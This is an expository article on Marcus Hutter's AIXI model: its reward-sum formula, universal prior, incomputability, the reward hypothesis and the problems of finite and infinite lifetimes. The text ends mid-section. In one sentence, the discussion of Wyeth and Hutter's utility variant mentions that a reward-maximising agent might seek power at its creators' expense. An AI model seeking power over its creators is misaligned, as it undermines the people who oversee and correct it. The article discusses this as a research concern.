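# AIXI's Objective: Total Reward over a Finite Lifetime in an Unknown Environment

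## The agent, its environment and the AIXI formula

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker that starts out not knowing how its environment responds to its actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent receives numerical rewards and tries to maximize their total. At each step, AIXI picks the action with the largest expected total reward up to a fixed last step. This expectation is a weighted average over every environment that a computer program could describe, with more weight on those that short programs describe.

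Hutter grants the agent unlimited computing power, but argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that a hard problem remains. Unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial because the rules state the problem completely, but driving a car or surviving in nature remains nontrivial because it is a challenge even to say exactly what the problem is. He offers AIXI as a definition of that general problem.

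### The cycle of action and percept

Time runs in steps 1, 2, …, m, where m is the agent's lifetime, the last step whose reward counts. At step k the agent performs an action $a_k$ and the environment responds with a percept $e_k = (o_k, r_k)$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter's page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number and can be uninformative for long stretches. In chess, for example, it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move.

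The agent and environment can be pictured as two machines joined by two tapes. In step k, the agent writes $a_k$ on one tape, the environment reads it and writes $e_k$ on the other, and the agent reads $e_k$ before step k + 1 begins. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The arrangement is symmetrical except that the agent has to maximise reward and the environment does not. Hutter explains this asymmetry by saying that people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

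The full record of actions and percepts before step k is the history,

$$h_{<k} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{k-1} e_{k-1}.$$

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An environment is a rule for the other half of the exchange: given the history and the latest action, it gives the probability of each next percept. The letter μ stands for the true environment, the one that actually generates the agent's percepts, and its rule is

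$$\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k).$$

Multiplying these probabilities from step 1 to step k gives the probability of a whole run of percepts, provided that the agent performs a given run of actions:

$$\mu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \mu(e_i \mid h_{<i}\, a_i).$$

Here $e_{1:k}$ abbreviates $e_1 \dots e_k$. The double bar marks the actions as conditions, to which the environment assigns no probability. A percept can depend on actions up to its own step but not on later ones.

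The first of these formulas conditions on the entire history, which is unusual. Reinforcement learning commonly makes the Markov assumption, under which the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. An agent in such a world can return to a state, try a different action and compare the results. Hutter does not assume this, or that the environment's rules stay the same over time, or that the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment's condition. He treats the complete history as the state, and since a history grows at every step, no state ever occurs twice. "Every moment in the universe is unique!" he writes in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the April 2000 report that introduced the model.

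Hutter imagines an agent that exchanges about $2^{16}$ bits with its environment at each step and lives for about $2^{32}$ steps, or some four billion. There are about $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of an action and a percept. The agent cannot try every action or meet every percept even once, so it has to learn from situations that only resemble the present one. Hutter nevertheless assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that the rewards are bounded. Because the set of actions is finite, a best action exists.

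### Programs and their weights

AIXI is not given μ, so it needs a set of candidate environments and a way to weight them. Both come from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine U can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a program q that describes it. A program can therefore represent an environment. Given q and the agent's first k actions, U outputs the first k percepts, written $U(q, a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}$.

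Each program q is a string of ℓ(q) bits, and AIXI gives it the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. One extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight. The weight equals the probability that ℓ(q) tosses of a fair coin spell out q. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights of all valid programs add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

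The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest theory consistent with the facts. In the slides for his course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter asks for the next term of 1, 2, 3, 4. The rule $x_i = i$ gives 5, while the rule $x_i = i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$ also fits the first four terms but gives 29. Nearly everyone answers 5. Program length quantifies this preference, since the second rule takes more bits to write down.

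The length of the shortest program that prints a string x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x,

$$K(x) = \min_q \{\ell(q) : U(q) = x\}.$$

A million ones in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a typical random string has no description shorter than itself. The same measure applies to environments encoded as strings. Many programs can produce the same environment ν, but the shortest contributes most to its total weight, which is therefore roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

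The lengths depend on the choice of U, but switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because a fixed-length interpreter lets one machine run programs written for the other. Theorists often treat this constant as negligible. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, caution that it may matter in practice, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a stronger result, that AIXI may not converge to optimal behaviour if its universal prior is badly chosen.

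### The formula, read from the inside out

It helps to begin with an agent that does know its environment. Hutter calls it AIμ. Its value at a history is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, on the condition that it acts as well as possible from there on:

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \big[\, r_k + V^*_\mu(h_{<k}\, a_k e_k) \,\big]\; \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}\, a_k).$$

The value is zero after step m, so one can compute the earlier values by working backwards from the end of the agent's life. This is standard sequential decision theory, as Hutter stresses, and AIμ is optimal by construction.

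AIXI comes from a single substitution. In place of the unknown μ, Hutter puts the universal mixture ξ, which adds up the weights of all programs that would have produced the given percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Written out in full, the action of AIXI at step k is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[\, r_k + \dots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

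The innermost sum, on the far right, is taken over the programs that reproduce one complete course of events from step 1 to step m. This course consists of the actual history, which is fixed, followed by one imagined future with particular actions and percepts. Experience enters the formula because a program that gets even one past percept wrong contributes nothing, however short it is. Each program that fits contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and the total measures how plausible that future is.

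The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards in that future. It omits rewards from before step k because no present action can change them, so maximising the remaining reward also maximises the total over the whole life. Multiplying the bracket by the plausibility and adding the results over the possible percepts gives a weighted sum. Turning this into an average would require dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the history so far. Hutter leaves out the division because it would scale every action's score by the same factor and not change the ranking.

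The formula maximizes over actions (max), which the agent chooses, and averages over percepts (Σ), which it does not control. The two operations alternate in the order of events because the agent sees $e_k$ before it chooses $a_{k+1}$.

A toy case shows what the alternation is worth. Suppose that two steps remain, the actions are left and right, and only two programs fit the history. One has 10 bits and pays a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, at both steps. The other has 11 bits and pays the reverse. If the agent goes left first, the reward reveals which program is running, and the second action can then be the right one for it. The total is 2 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer, which gives a score of

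$$2 \cdot 2^{-10} + 1 \cdot 2^{-11} = 5/2048.$$

Going right first scores $1 \cdot 2^{-10} + 2 \cdot 2^{-11} = 4/2048$, so AIXI goes left. Dividing the scores by the total weight, 3/2048, gives expected rewards of 5/3 for left and 4/3 for right. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than going left twice, which has an expected reward of 4/3. AIXI's expected reward is 1/3 higher because it can choose its second action after seeing the result of the first.

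All the programs in the sum are deterministic, which may look like a restriction to worlds without chance. It is not one. A noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic environments, so the sum already covers it. Recent work often writes ξ directly as such a mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for instance, has

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}),$$

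where ν runs over a class of candidate environments with prior weights w(ν), and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the environment ξ. With weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ the two versions of ξ agree up to a multiplicative constant, as Hutter argued in 2000. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) relies on the same correspondence for the simpler case of prediction without actions. Agreement up to a constant means that the ratio of the two versions stays within fixed bounds. It does not make them equal, and where two actions score almost the same, the versions could rank them differently.

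### Why no computer can run it

The formula defines what AIXI does but doesn't provide a way to compute it. With 2 actions and 4 percepts, there are 8 combinations per step, so looking ahead ten steps means considering more than a billion futures. A sufficiently large computer could handle that, but not the innermost sum, which ranges over infinitely many programs. Some of these programs run forever without printing the next percept, and no general procedure can identify them all. K is incomputable for the same reason. Finding shorter and shorter programs gives tighter upper bounds on K, but one can never be sure of having found the shortest.

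The book's page describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that an algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the correct action, though nobody could tell when it had settled. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *new intro textbook on aixi* says that if two actions have exactly equal expected values, successive approximations may keep switching which one they rank higher, so that the guesses never settle. The commenter says a good approximation of AIXI can still be computed in the limit, and that is probably the more useful statement for most purposes.

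Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. He shows that it is superior, in a precise sense, to any other agent with a program of length $l$ and a computing time of $t$ per step. Its own computing time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which makes it impractical. Cruder approximations can be run, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

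AIXI's incomputability also limits the worlds it can consider. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, so it cannot consider a world that contains itself or a second AIXI, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

### Where the model comes from

Hutter's report of April 2000 already contains the formula, but it uses "credits" for rewards and T for the lifetime. He names the model AIξ there, and in a footnote asks readers to say "aixi" and to write AIXI without Greek letters. A condensed version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, followed in December 2000. The 2005 book gives the full mathematical treatment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, dated January 2003 and published as a book chapter in 2007, is a gentler exposition that writes y for actions and x for percepts. The newest comprehensive account is *An Introduction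 to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a textbook of some 500 pages by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, who describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book.

Hutter has never presented the parts of the formula as his own inventions. The maxima and averages go back to Richard Bellman's work on sequential decisions in the 1950s. The universal mixture extends a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for cases where predictions don't affect what happens next, as in weather forecasting. Hutter added actions to the mixture and replaced μ with the result.

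### Three choices that need a reason

The theory requires someone to choose the machine U, the sets of actions and percepts, and the lifetime m. Hutter's description of it as parameter-free is therefore slightly generous, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "nearly parameter-free" instead. Hutter says in the condensed report that m is the only one of these choices on which the agent's behaviour depends non-trivially.

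Apart from these inputs, the formula could have taken a different form. The square bracket adds the rewards, but it could have contained another function of the percepts. The sum ends at m, so a reward at step m + 1 is ignored, however large it is. The weights on the right come from ξ, although μ generates the percepts the agent will actually receive.

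## Why the objective is a sum of rewards

The total reward of a whole life is $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m$. Where percepts depend on chance, a policy determines only how probable each possible total is. AIXI therefore ranks policies by their expected total, which multiplies every possible total by its probability and adds the results. For a policy π in a known environment μ, this expectation is the value

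$$V^\pi_\mu = \sum_{e_{1:m}} (r_1 + \dots + r_m)\; \mu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}),$$

where π supplies each action from the history before it. The objective has the same shape for AIμ and AIXI, and the arithmetic is easier with a known μ.

Hutter uses a long series of chess games to explain why the objective is a sum. Each step is one move, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it wins a game and 0 at every other step. An agent that maximised only the next reward would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another, because every opening move gives a reward of 0. It could recognise a good move only when it was one move from checkmate. An agent that maximises the sum tries to win as many games as it can in the steps it has. It also tries to win quickly, since a short game leaves more steps for later games.

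Hutter notes that the short-sighted agent would still play very bad chess if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces. It would consider the opponent's immediate reply but nothing after it, so it would accept a sacrificed knight even if checkmate followed three moves later.

AIXI also maximises exactly the rewards it is given. A draw and a loss both earn a reward of 0 in this series, so when the agent can no longer win, it does better to lose at once and start the next game than to defend for fifty moves. A designer who wants it to defend stubbornly has to give draws a higher reward than losses.

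Whether long exploration leads to a higher total depends on the number of steps in the sum. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps at an average reward of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps their totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it has 936 to the other agent's 900.

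### Past and future rewards

The total is the sum of past and future rewards, and AIXI's formula can leave out the past ones because they add the same amount to the score of every action. For the same reason, an optimal plan remains optimal while the agent carries it out. If the plan could lead to a history from which another continuation had a higher expected future reward, switching to it there would raise the expected total from step 1, so the original plan would not have been optimal. With a fixed lifetime m, choosing afresh at every step therefore produces the same behaviour as choosing a whole policy at the start.

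Not every objective splits in this way. If an agent maximised its largest single reward and had already received a 5, it would be indifferent to any later reward of 5 or less. It would have to remember the 5 to act well.

### The backward recursion

The split also lets us compute AIμ's values backwards from step m. Once the percept $e_k$ is known, the expected reward from step k onwards is $r_k$ plus the expected reward from step k + 1 onwards. The value of the action, $V^*_\mu(h_{<k}\, a_k)$, is the average of this sum over the possible percepts, and the value of the history is the value of its best action.

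For example, suppose an agent lives for two steps. At step 1 it can collect, for a reward of 4, or search, for a reward of 1. If it collects, it receives a reward of 1 at step 2 whatever it does. If it searches, it sees a signal with probability 1/2. At step 2 it can then dig, for a reward of 8 if there was a signal and 0 otherwise, or leave, for a reward of 2 either way.

The calculation begins at step 2. With a signal, digging is best and is worth 8. Without one, leaving is best and is worth 2. At step 1 the values are therefore

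$$V^*_\mu(\text{collect}) = 4 + 1 = 5,$$

$$V^*_\mu(\text{search}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 2) = 6.$$

The agent searches, although collecting pays four times as much at step 1, because the signal will tell it whether to dig.

Other objectives also allow such a calculation. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives similar recursions for the discounted maximum of the rewards and for the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average reward by its variability. Ease of calculation helps explain why sums are so widely used in reinforcement learning, but it is a weak reason for AIXI to use one, since Hutter assumes the agent has unlimited computing power.

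### Timing, risk and scale

A plain sum does not depend on when rewards arrive. The reward sequences 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both total 2, so AIXI has no preference between them, whereas discounting would usually give the first a higher value. AIXI still values an early success that makes later ones possible, such as a quick win in the chess series. Similarly, getting money early can be better because it earns interest, which leads to larger rewards later.

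People don't always share this indifference. Someone might prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same good and bad years in a different order. To express that preference, the reward at each step must depend on earlier steps, for instance by including a bonus for improvement. AIXI's framework allows such rewards.

AIXI is also risk-neutral. It prefers an even chance of 11 or 0 to a certain 5, because the gamble has an expected reward of 5.5. Risk neutrality is easiest to defend when the agent faces many independent gambles of similar size. Over 100 such choices, always gambling gives an expected total of 550, compared with a certain 500, and the total falls below 500 about 18% of the time. Over 1,000 choices, it falls below the certain total only about 0.2% of the time. This defence doesn't apply to a single gamble that puts most of a life's reward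 at stake.

A more cautious agent could maximise the expected square root of its total reward. The gamble would then score ½√11 ≈ 1.66 and the certain 5 would score √5 ≈ 2.24, so the agent would take the certain 5. However, past rewards would affect its decisions. With 1,000 already received, the gamble scores ½(√1011 + √1000) ≈ 31.710 and the certain 5 scores √1005 ≈ 31.702, so the same agent would gamble.

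A risk-averse agent does not always need to consider past rewards when choosing an action. For example, it could maximise the expectation of $-e^{-\lambda G}$, where G is the total reward and λ is a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, past rewards multiply every action's score by the same positive factor and don't change which action is best. For utilities without this property, *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the standard remedy of adding the running total of rewards to the state. AIXI already has this total because its history contains every past reward. Hutter could therefore have put $\sqrt{r_1 + \dots + r_m}$ in the square bracket without changing the rest of the formula.

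Multiplying every reward by a positive number b and then adding a constant c does not change the ranking of policies, because each total G becomes bG + cm, and cm is the same for every policy. In the two-step example, doubling the rewards and adding 3 to each turns the values 5 and 6 into 16 and 18. Hutter can therefore assume that rewards are never negative without losing generality. For example, adding 1 turns chess rewards of −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2. Adding a constant is safe only when every life lasts m steps, because a positive constant would favour survival if the environment could stop early.

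AIXI's rewards are also evidence, which complicates rescaling them. Rescaling them only inside the square bracket does not change AIXI's behaviour. But rescaling the rewards that the agent receives changes its percepts, and the programs that print the new percepts may be slightly longer or shorter than the old ones. The resulting change in weights could alter a very close decision.

A bonus that depends on the history can change behaviour much more. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and tries to beat the previous day's time to stay motivated. If the runner values each improvement but does not mind slowing down, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again indefinitely. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged only if it equals the change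 in some score Φ, so that every loss of Φ cancels an earlier gain.

In chess, Φ could be the agent's advantage in pieces, set to zero at the start and end of each game and at step m. The bonuses in a game would then add up to zero. The agent would get feedback at almost every capture, and its best policy would still be the one that wins the most games.

### A single reward at the last step

With a finite lifetime, a sum can represent any utility function over complete histories. Let u be a function that assigns a number to every possible record of actions and observations from step 1 to step m. The designer sets every reward before step m to zero and pays the whole utility at the end:

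$$r_1 = \dots = r_{m-1} = 0, \qquad r_m = u(a_1 o_1 \dots a_m o_m).$$

The rewards now sum to u. This construction is valid because AIXI's framework allows a reward to depend on the entire history. The rewards are also bounded, because there are finitely many complete histories. The construction requires a finite lifetime because it gives the reward at the last step.

The utility can also arrive in instalments. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define each reward as the change in utility that the latest step brings about,

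$$r_k = u(h_{1:k}) - u(h_{<k}),$$

where u now scores unfinished histories as well and gives the empty history a score of 0. When the agent adds up these changes, all the intermediate terms cancel and the total is again the utility of the complete history.

A sum of rewards can therefore express any goal of this kind for AIμ. For example, the designer can express the goal "maximise the square root of the total income" by giving that square root as the reward at step m.

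AIXI gains less from the construction because it has to learn what is rewarded. If every reward before step m is zero, it receives no evidence about u until it has no actions left. Two programs may print the same observations and the same zeros but end with opposite final rewards. Both fit the history equally well, so AIXI can weight them only by their lengths. It would spend its life acting on a mixture of guesses about u, weighted toward the simple ones. Spreading the reward over earlier steps helps to the extent that the early rewards reveal which histories will score well.

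### Reward sums as an account of goals

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton made a broader claim in 2004, now known as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues set out the exact conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, in which each possible history has some probability. Their first four conditions are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, made famous:

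- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is preferred to the other or the two are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third lottery C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

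A preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when it ranks options by the expected value of some utility function u. We can then split u into rewards given at successive time steps, which add up to u. The four axioms are therefore enough to justify a sum of rewards when each reward may depend on the whole history, as AIXI's may.

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action, and these require a fifth axiom. For a plain sum, the axiom is that an agent facing an even chance of two histories must not care which one is delayed by an extra step. Suppose the extra step is worth 1 and the histories are worth 10 and 2. The expected total is ½(1 + 10) + ½ · 2 = 6.5 if the better history is delayed, and ½ · 10 + ½(1 + 2) = 6.5 if the worse one is.

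Some simple tasks violate the fifth axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues showed that certain tasks have no Markov reward, and they gave efficient algorithms for finding one where it exists. In a simplified version of one of their counterexamples, an agent walks through two rooms and has to press the left button in one and the right button in the other. Let the rewards for the left and right buttons be $x_L$ and $x_R$ in the first room and $y_L$ and $y_R$ in the second. Then $x_L + y_R$ and $x_R + y_L$ must both be larger than $x_L + y_L$ and $x_R + y_R$. This is impossible because the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two. A reward that depends on the history can express the task by giving 1 in the second room if the buttons differ. AIXI can receive such a reward, so the result restricts it less than it restricts an agent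 with Markov rewards.

The other four axioms are harder to avoid, and not every reasonable goal obeys them. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected fares, provided that expected energy use stays within a budget. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the budget. Plan B earns 3 and uses one unit more than the budget, while plan C earns 0 and uses one unit less. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. But an even lottery between B and C meets the budget on average and has expected fares of 1.5, so the company prefers it to an even lottery between A and C, which has expected fares of only 0.5. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case. No utility function over histories can reproduce these preferences, because the budget applies to an average across histories and not to each one.

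A company that put safety absolutely first would violate continuity, since it would not accept even a tiny increase in the risk of an accident for any amount of extra fares. In a known environment with a finite lifetime, a sum of rewards can still produce the same behaviour. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in accident risk between any two of them, and a large enough penalty for accidents will outweigh any gain in fares. The size of that penalty depends on the environment μ, so a designer who does not know μ cannot calculate it.

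A reward with several components can express more than a single scalar reward can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a multidimensional Markov reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues respond that this added expressivity requires violating at least one of their axioms. That conflict is a reason to reject either multidimensional rewards or an axiom, depending on how binding one considers the axioms.

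Completeness is perhaps the most disputed of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals with incomparable parts. Justice and mercy are a standard example. An agent that must act will choose between them, but its choice doesn't prove that one was better or that they were equal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

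The best argument for using rewards in AIXI is practical. Legg and Hutter ask how an agent can know its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in language would require too much of the agent, since even a dog couldn't understand the explanation. A signal that indicates how good the current situation is requires very little. The agent's goal is always to get more reward, but the people who give the reward can use it to teach chess today and something else tomorrow. Abel and Ho treat rewards as one of many languages for goals, and list several that can express more than Markov rewards, including constrained and risk-sensitive objectives. They attribute much of the appeal of Markov rewards to ease of computation, which matters less for AIXI than having a way to communicate the goal.

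In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter keep AIXI's universal mixture but replace the reward sum with a utility function u over histories, so the environment need only produce observations. They do this partly because an agent that maximises an external reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever reward the creators chose. The same scheme covers earlier proposals such as Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which pursue surprising observations.

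A built-in utility function u also solves the problem of the single final reward, because the agent no longer has to guess u. But the designer has to define u for every possible history in advance, and nobody can redirect the agent later by rewarding something else.

For the generalisation to cover infinite histories, Wyeth and Hutter also require u to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as closely as one likes. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, an agent's utility is 1 − 1/t if it first performs action 1 at step t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step always gives more utility, but waiting forever gives none, so no policy is optimal. With a lifetime of 100 steps, the agent would wait until step 100 and receive 0.99.

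## Why the lifetime is finite

Setting a last step guarantees that a best policy exists in every environment AIXI considers, as it did for the agent that waited until step 100. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum $r_{\max}$, the total over $m$ steps cannot exceed $m \cdot r_{\max}$, so every policy has a finite value. Because the sets of actions and percepts are finite, there are only finitely many distinct policies over $m$ steps, so at least one must have the highest value. The backward recursion can also start from the last step.

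Hutter collects these conditions in his finiteness assumption:

- The set of percepts is finite.
- The set of actions is finite.
- Rewards are nonnegative and bounded.
- The lifetime m is finite.

Either finite percepts or bounded rewards is enough for expected values to exist, though some of Hutter's arguments need both. Nonnegative rewards matter for the computable version, AIXItl. Hutter adds that many theorems still hold if one relaxes some of these conditions. He chose a finite lifetime m mainly because the limit might not exist as m goes to infinity, and keeping the best policy computable was a lesser reason.

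Hutter's example lifetime of $2^{32}$ steps would last about 136 years at one step per second. He pictures the agent at around step $2^{24}$, or 17 million, and expects nothing useful from it in roughly the first $2^{16}$ steps, which would take 18 hours. His proofs don't depend on these figures, but he wants his theorems to be informative at this scale.

A finite search can still be enormous. With 2 actions and 2 percepts, each step multiplies the number of possible futures by 4, so 20 steps give $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, branches. There are far more policies, because a policy needs an action for each of the $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ percept records the agent might have when it chooses, which makes $2^{1{,}048{,}575}$ policies. The backward recursion avoids comparing them one by one because it finds the best action separately at each history. But the number of branches still grows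 exponentially with the lifetime, and for $2^{32}$ steps it has about 2.6 billion digits.

### Sums and averages without a last step

Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 1 at every other step. The first earns about twice as much over a long finite lifetime, but over an infinite lifetime both totals are infinite, so we can't rank the policies by total reward.

This problem is hard to avoid. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a general version for Markov environments in which rewards at different times can have different weights. If the weights add up to infinity and some policy has a chance of never reaching an end state, then some choice of rewards gives some policy an infinite value. A plain sum gives every reward a weight of 1, so its weights add up to infinity. Even a 1%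 chance of collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever makes the expected total infinite.

One could instead find the best action for each finite m and see where it settles as m grows. It may never settle. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes a reward sequence with one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Suppose that going left at step 1 commits the agent to this sequence, and going right commits it to the opposite one, with a 0 for every 1 and a 1 for every 0. The totals are then:

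| Lifetime m | Total after left | Total after right | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | left |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | right |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | left |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | right |

The pattern continues forever, so "the best first action for a very long life" has no meaning here.

Dividing the total by m gives the average reward per step. For a finite m this doesn't change how policies rank, since it divides every policy's total by the same number. For an infinite lifetime the average stays bounded, but it may still not converge. In the doubling sequence it swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

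Even where the long-run average exists, it is unaffected by any finite stretch of bad behaviour. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step from then on has an average of 0.5 after two million steps and 0.999 after a billion. In the limit its average is 1, the same as if it had earned 1 from the start. So an agent that maximises the long-run average has no reason to act well during any finite period.

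A refinement called the differential gain adds up each reward's difference from the long-run average. It distinguishes the two agents, giving the late starter −1,000,000 and the other 0. It works in Markov environments where the agent keeps returning to a single set of states. In AIXI's much wider class of environments, the running total may oscillate, which Hutter regards as the old convergence problem in a slightly different form.

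### Immortal agents are lazy

The best action can also stop changing as m grows and still be a terrible choice for an immortal agent. Hutter gives an example under the slogan "Immortal agents are lazy". Each day the agent either works for a reward of 0 or takes a day off, which gives a reward of 1 if it has earned the holiday. Working s days in a row earns s² days of holiday.

One long stretch of work earns more than several short ones. Two separate stretches of 5 days earn 50 days off, while a single stretch of 10 days earns 100. The best plan is therefore to do all the work first and then rest until the end, with s chosen so that

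$$s + s^2 = m.$$

If m = 110, the agent works for 10 days and rests for 100, for a total reward of 100. If it alternated 2 days of work with 4 days off, it would earn 72 in 18 cycles, which take 108 days. Working on day 109 and resting on day 110 would bring the total to 73.

The longer the agent's lifetime m, the longer it should work at the start. The best plan for 10,100 days begins with 100 days of work, and the best plan for 1,001,000 days begins with 1,000. As m grows, the share of the lifetime spent working becomes negligible, and the average reward under the best plan approaches 1. But for any given day, such as day 500, working is the best action if m is large enough. An agent that chooses each day's action by letting m go to infinity therefore works forever and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result.

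An immortal agent could do very well in this environment. If it worked for 1 day and rested for 1, then worked for 2 and rested for 4, then 3 and 9, and so on, its average reward would approach 1. After ten such cycles it would have rested on 385 of 440 days. So good infinite plans exist, but taking the best action for each finite m and letting m grow doesn't lead to them.

The example uses AIμ, which knows the rule about holidays. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule by trying both actions for a while and then behave as AIμ does, because the simplest programs that fit its experience dominate ξ. This behavior is desirable when m is finite. When m is infinite, he thinks AIXI probably fails too, so the failure does not come from having to learn the rule.

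His 2006 paper gives a simpler case, in which the agent can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at any step k. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses the same schedule in its utility example. An agent with a finite lifetime again waits until its last step, while the limiting agent never acts and receives 0.

Both failures occur because the sum gives a reward the same weight whenever it arrives. Hutter considers this potentially acceptable for a finite m but says it can be catastrophic for an infinite one. An agent with a finite life eventually loses reward by delaying, because it runs out of steps, but an immortal agent can always put the reward off a little longer.

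### An infinite lifetime by construction

Hutter nevertheless found a way to define an AIXI with an infinite lifetime and no discounting. Fix the history before step k, and let $a_k^{(m)}$ be the best action at step k for lifetime m. He collects the actions that are best for m or for some longer lifetime, and then keeps those that remain in the collection however large m becomes:

$$A_k^{(\infty)} = \bigcap_{m \ge k} \{\, a_k^{(m')} : m' \ge m \,\}.$$

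Since there are finitely many actions, at least one is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. The set therefore contains at least one action, even if the values do not converge. If it contains several, the agent can take the first in alphabetical order.

This removes the parameter m, and Hutter calls the result mathematically elegant, but he was not satisfied with it, and the examples show why. The construction always produces an action but does not guarantee a good one. In the doubling sequence, left and right both belong to the set, so the choice between them depends on alphabetical order. In the holiday environment, the set contains only work, so the agent works forever.

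The infinite limit is harmless in some environments. Suppose life consists of episodes of at most 200 steps, and nothing the agent does in one episode affects another. Then, at every step, an agent that looks 200 steps ahead has the same best actions as one that looks a million steps ahead. Hutter conjectures, but does not prove, that the infinite limit also leads to correct behaviour in a wider class of environments he calls weakly separable. The holiday environment may fall outside that class, since a stretch of work can affect rewards arbitrarily far in the future.

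### Environments with a bounded total reward

Legg and Hutter put the restriction on the environments instead of the agent. They require that the total reward an environment pays over an infinite life never exceed 1:

$$V^\pi_\mu = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r_k\Big] \le 1.$$

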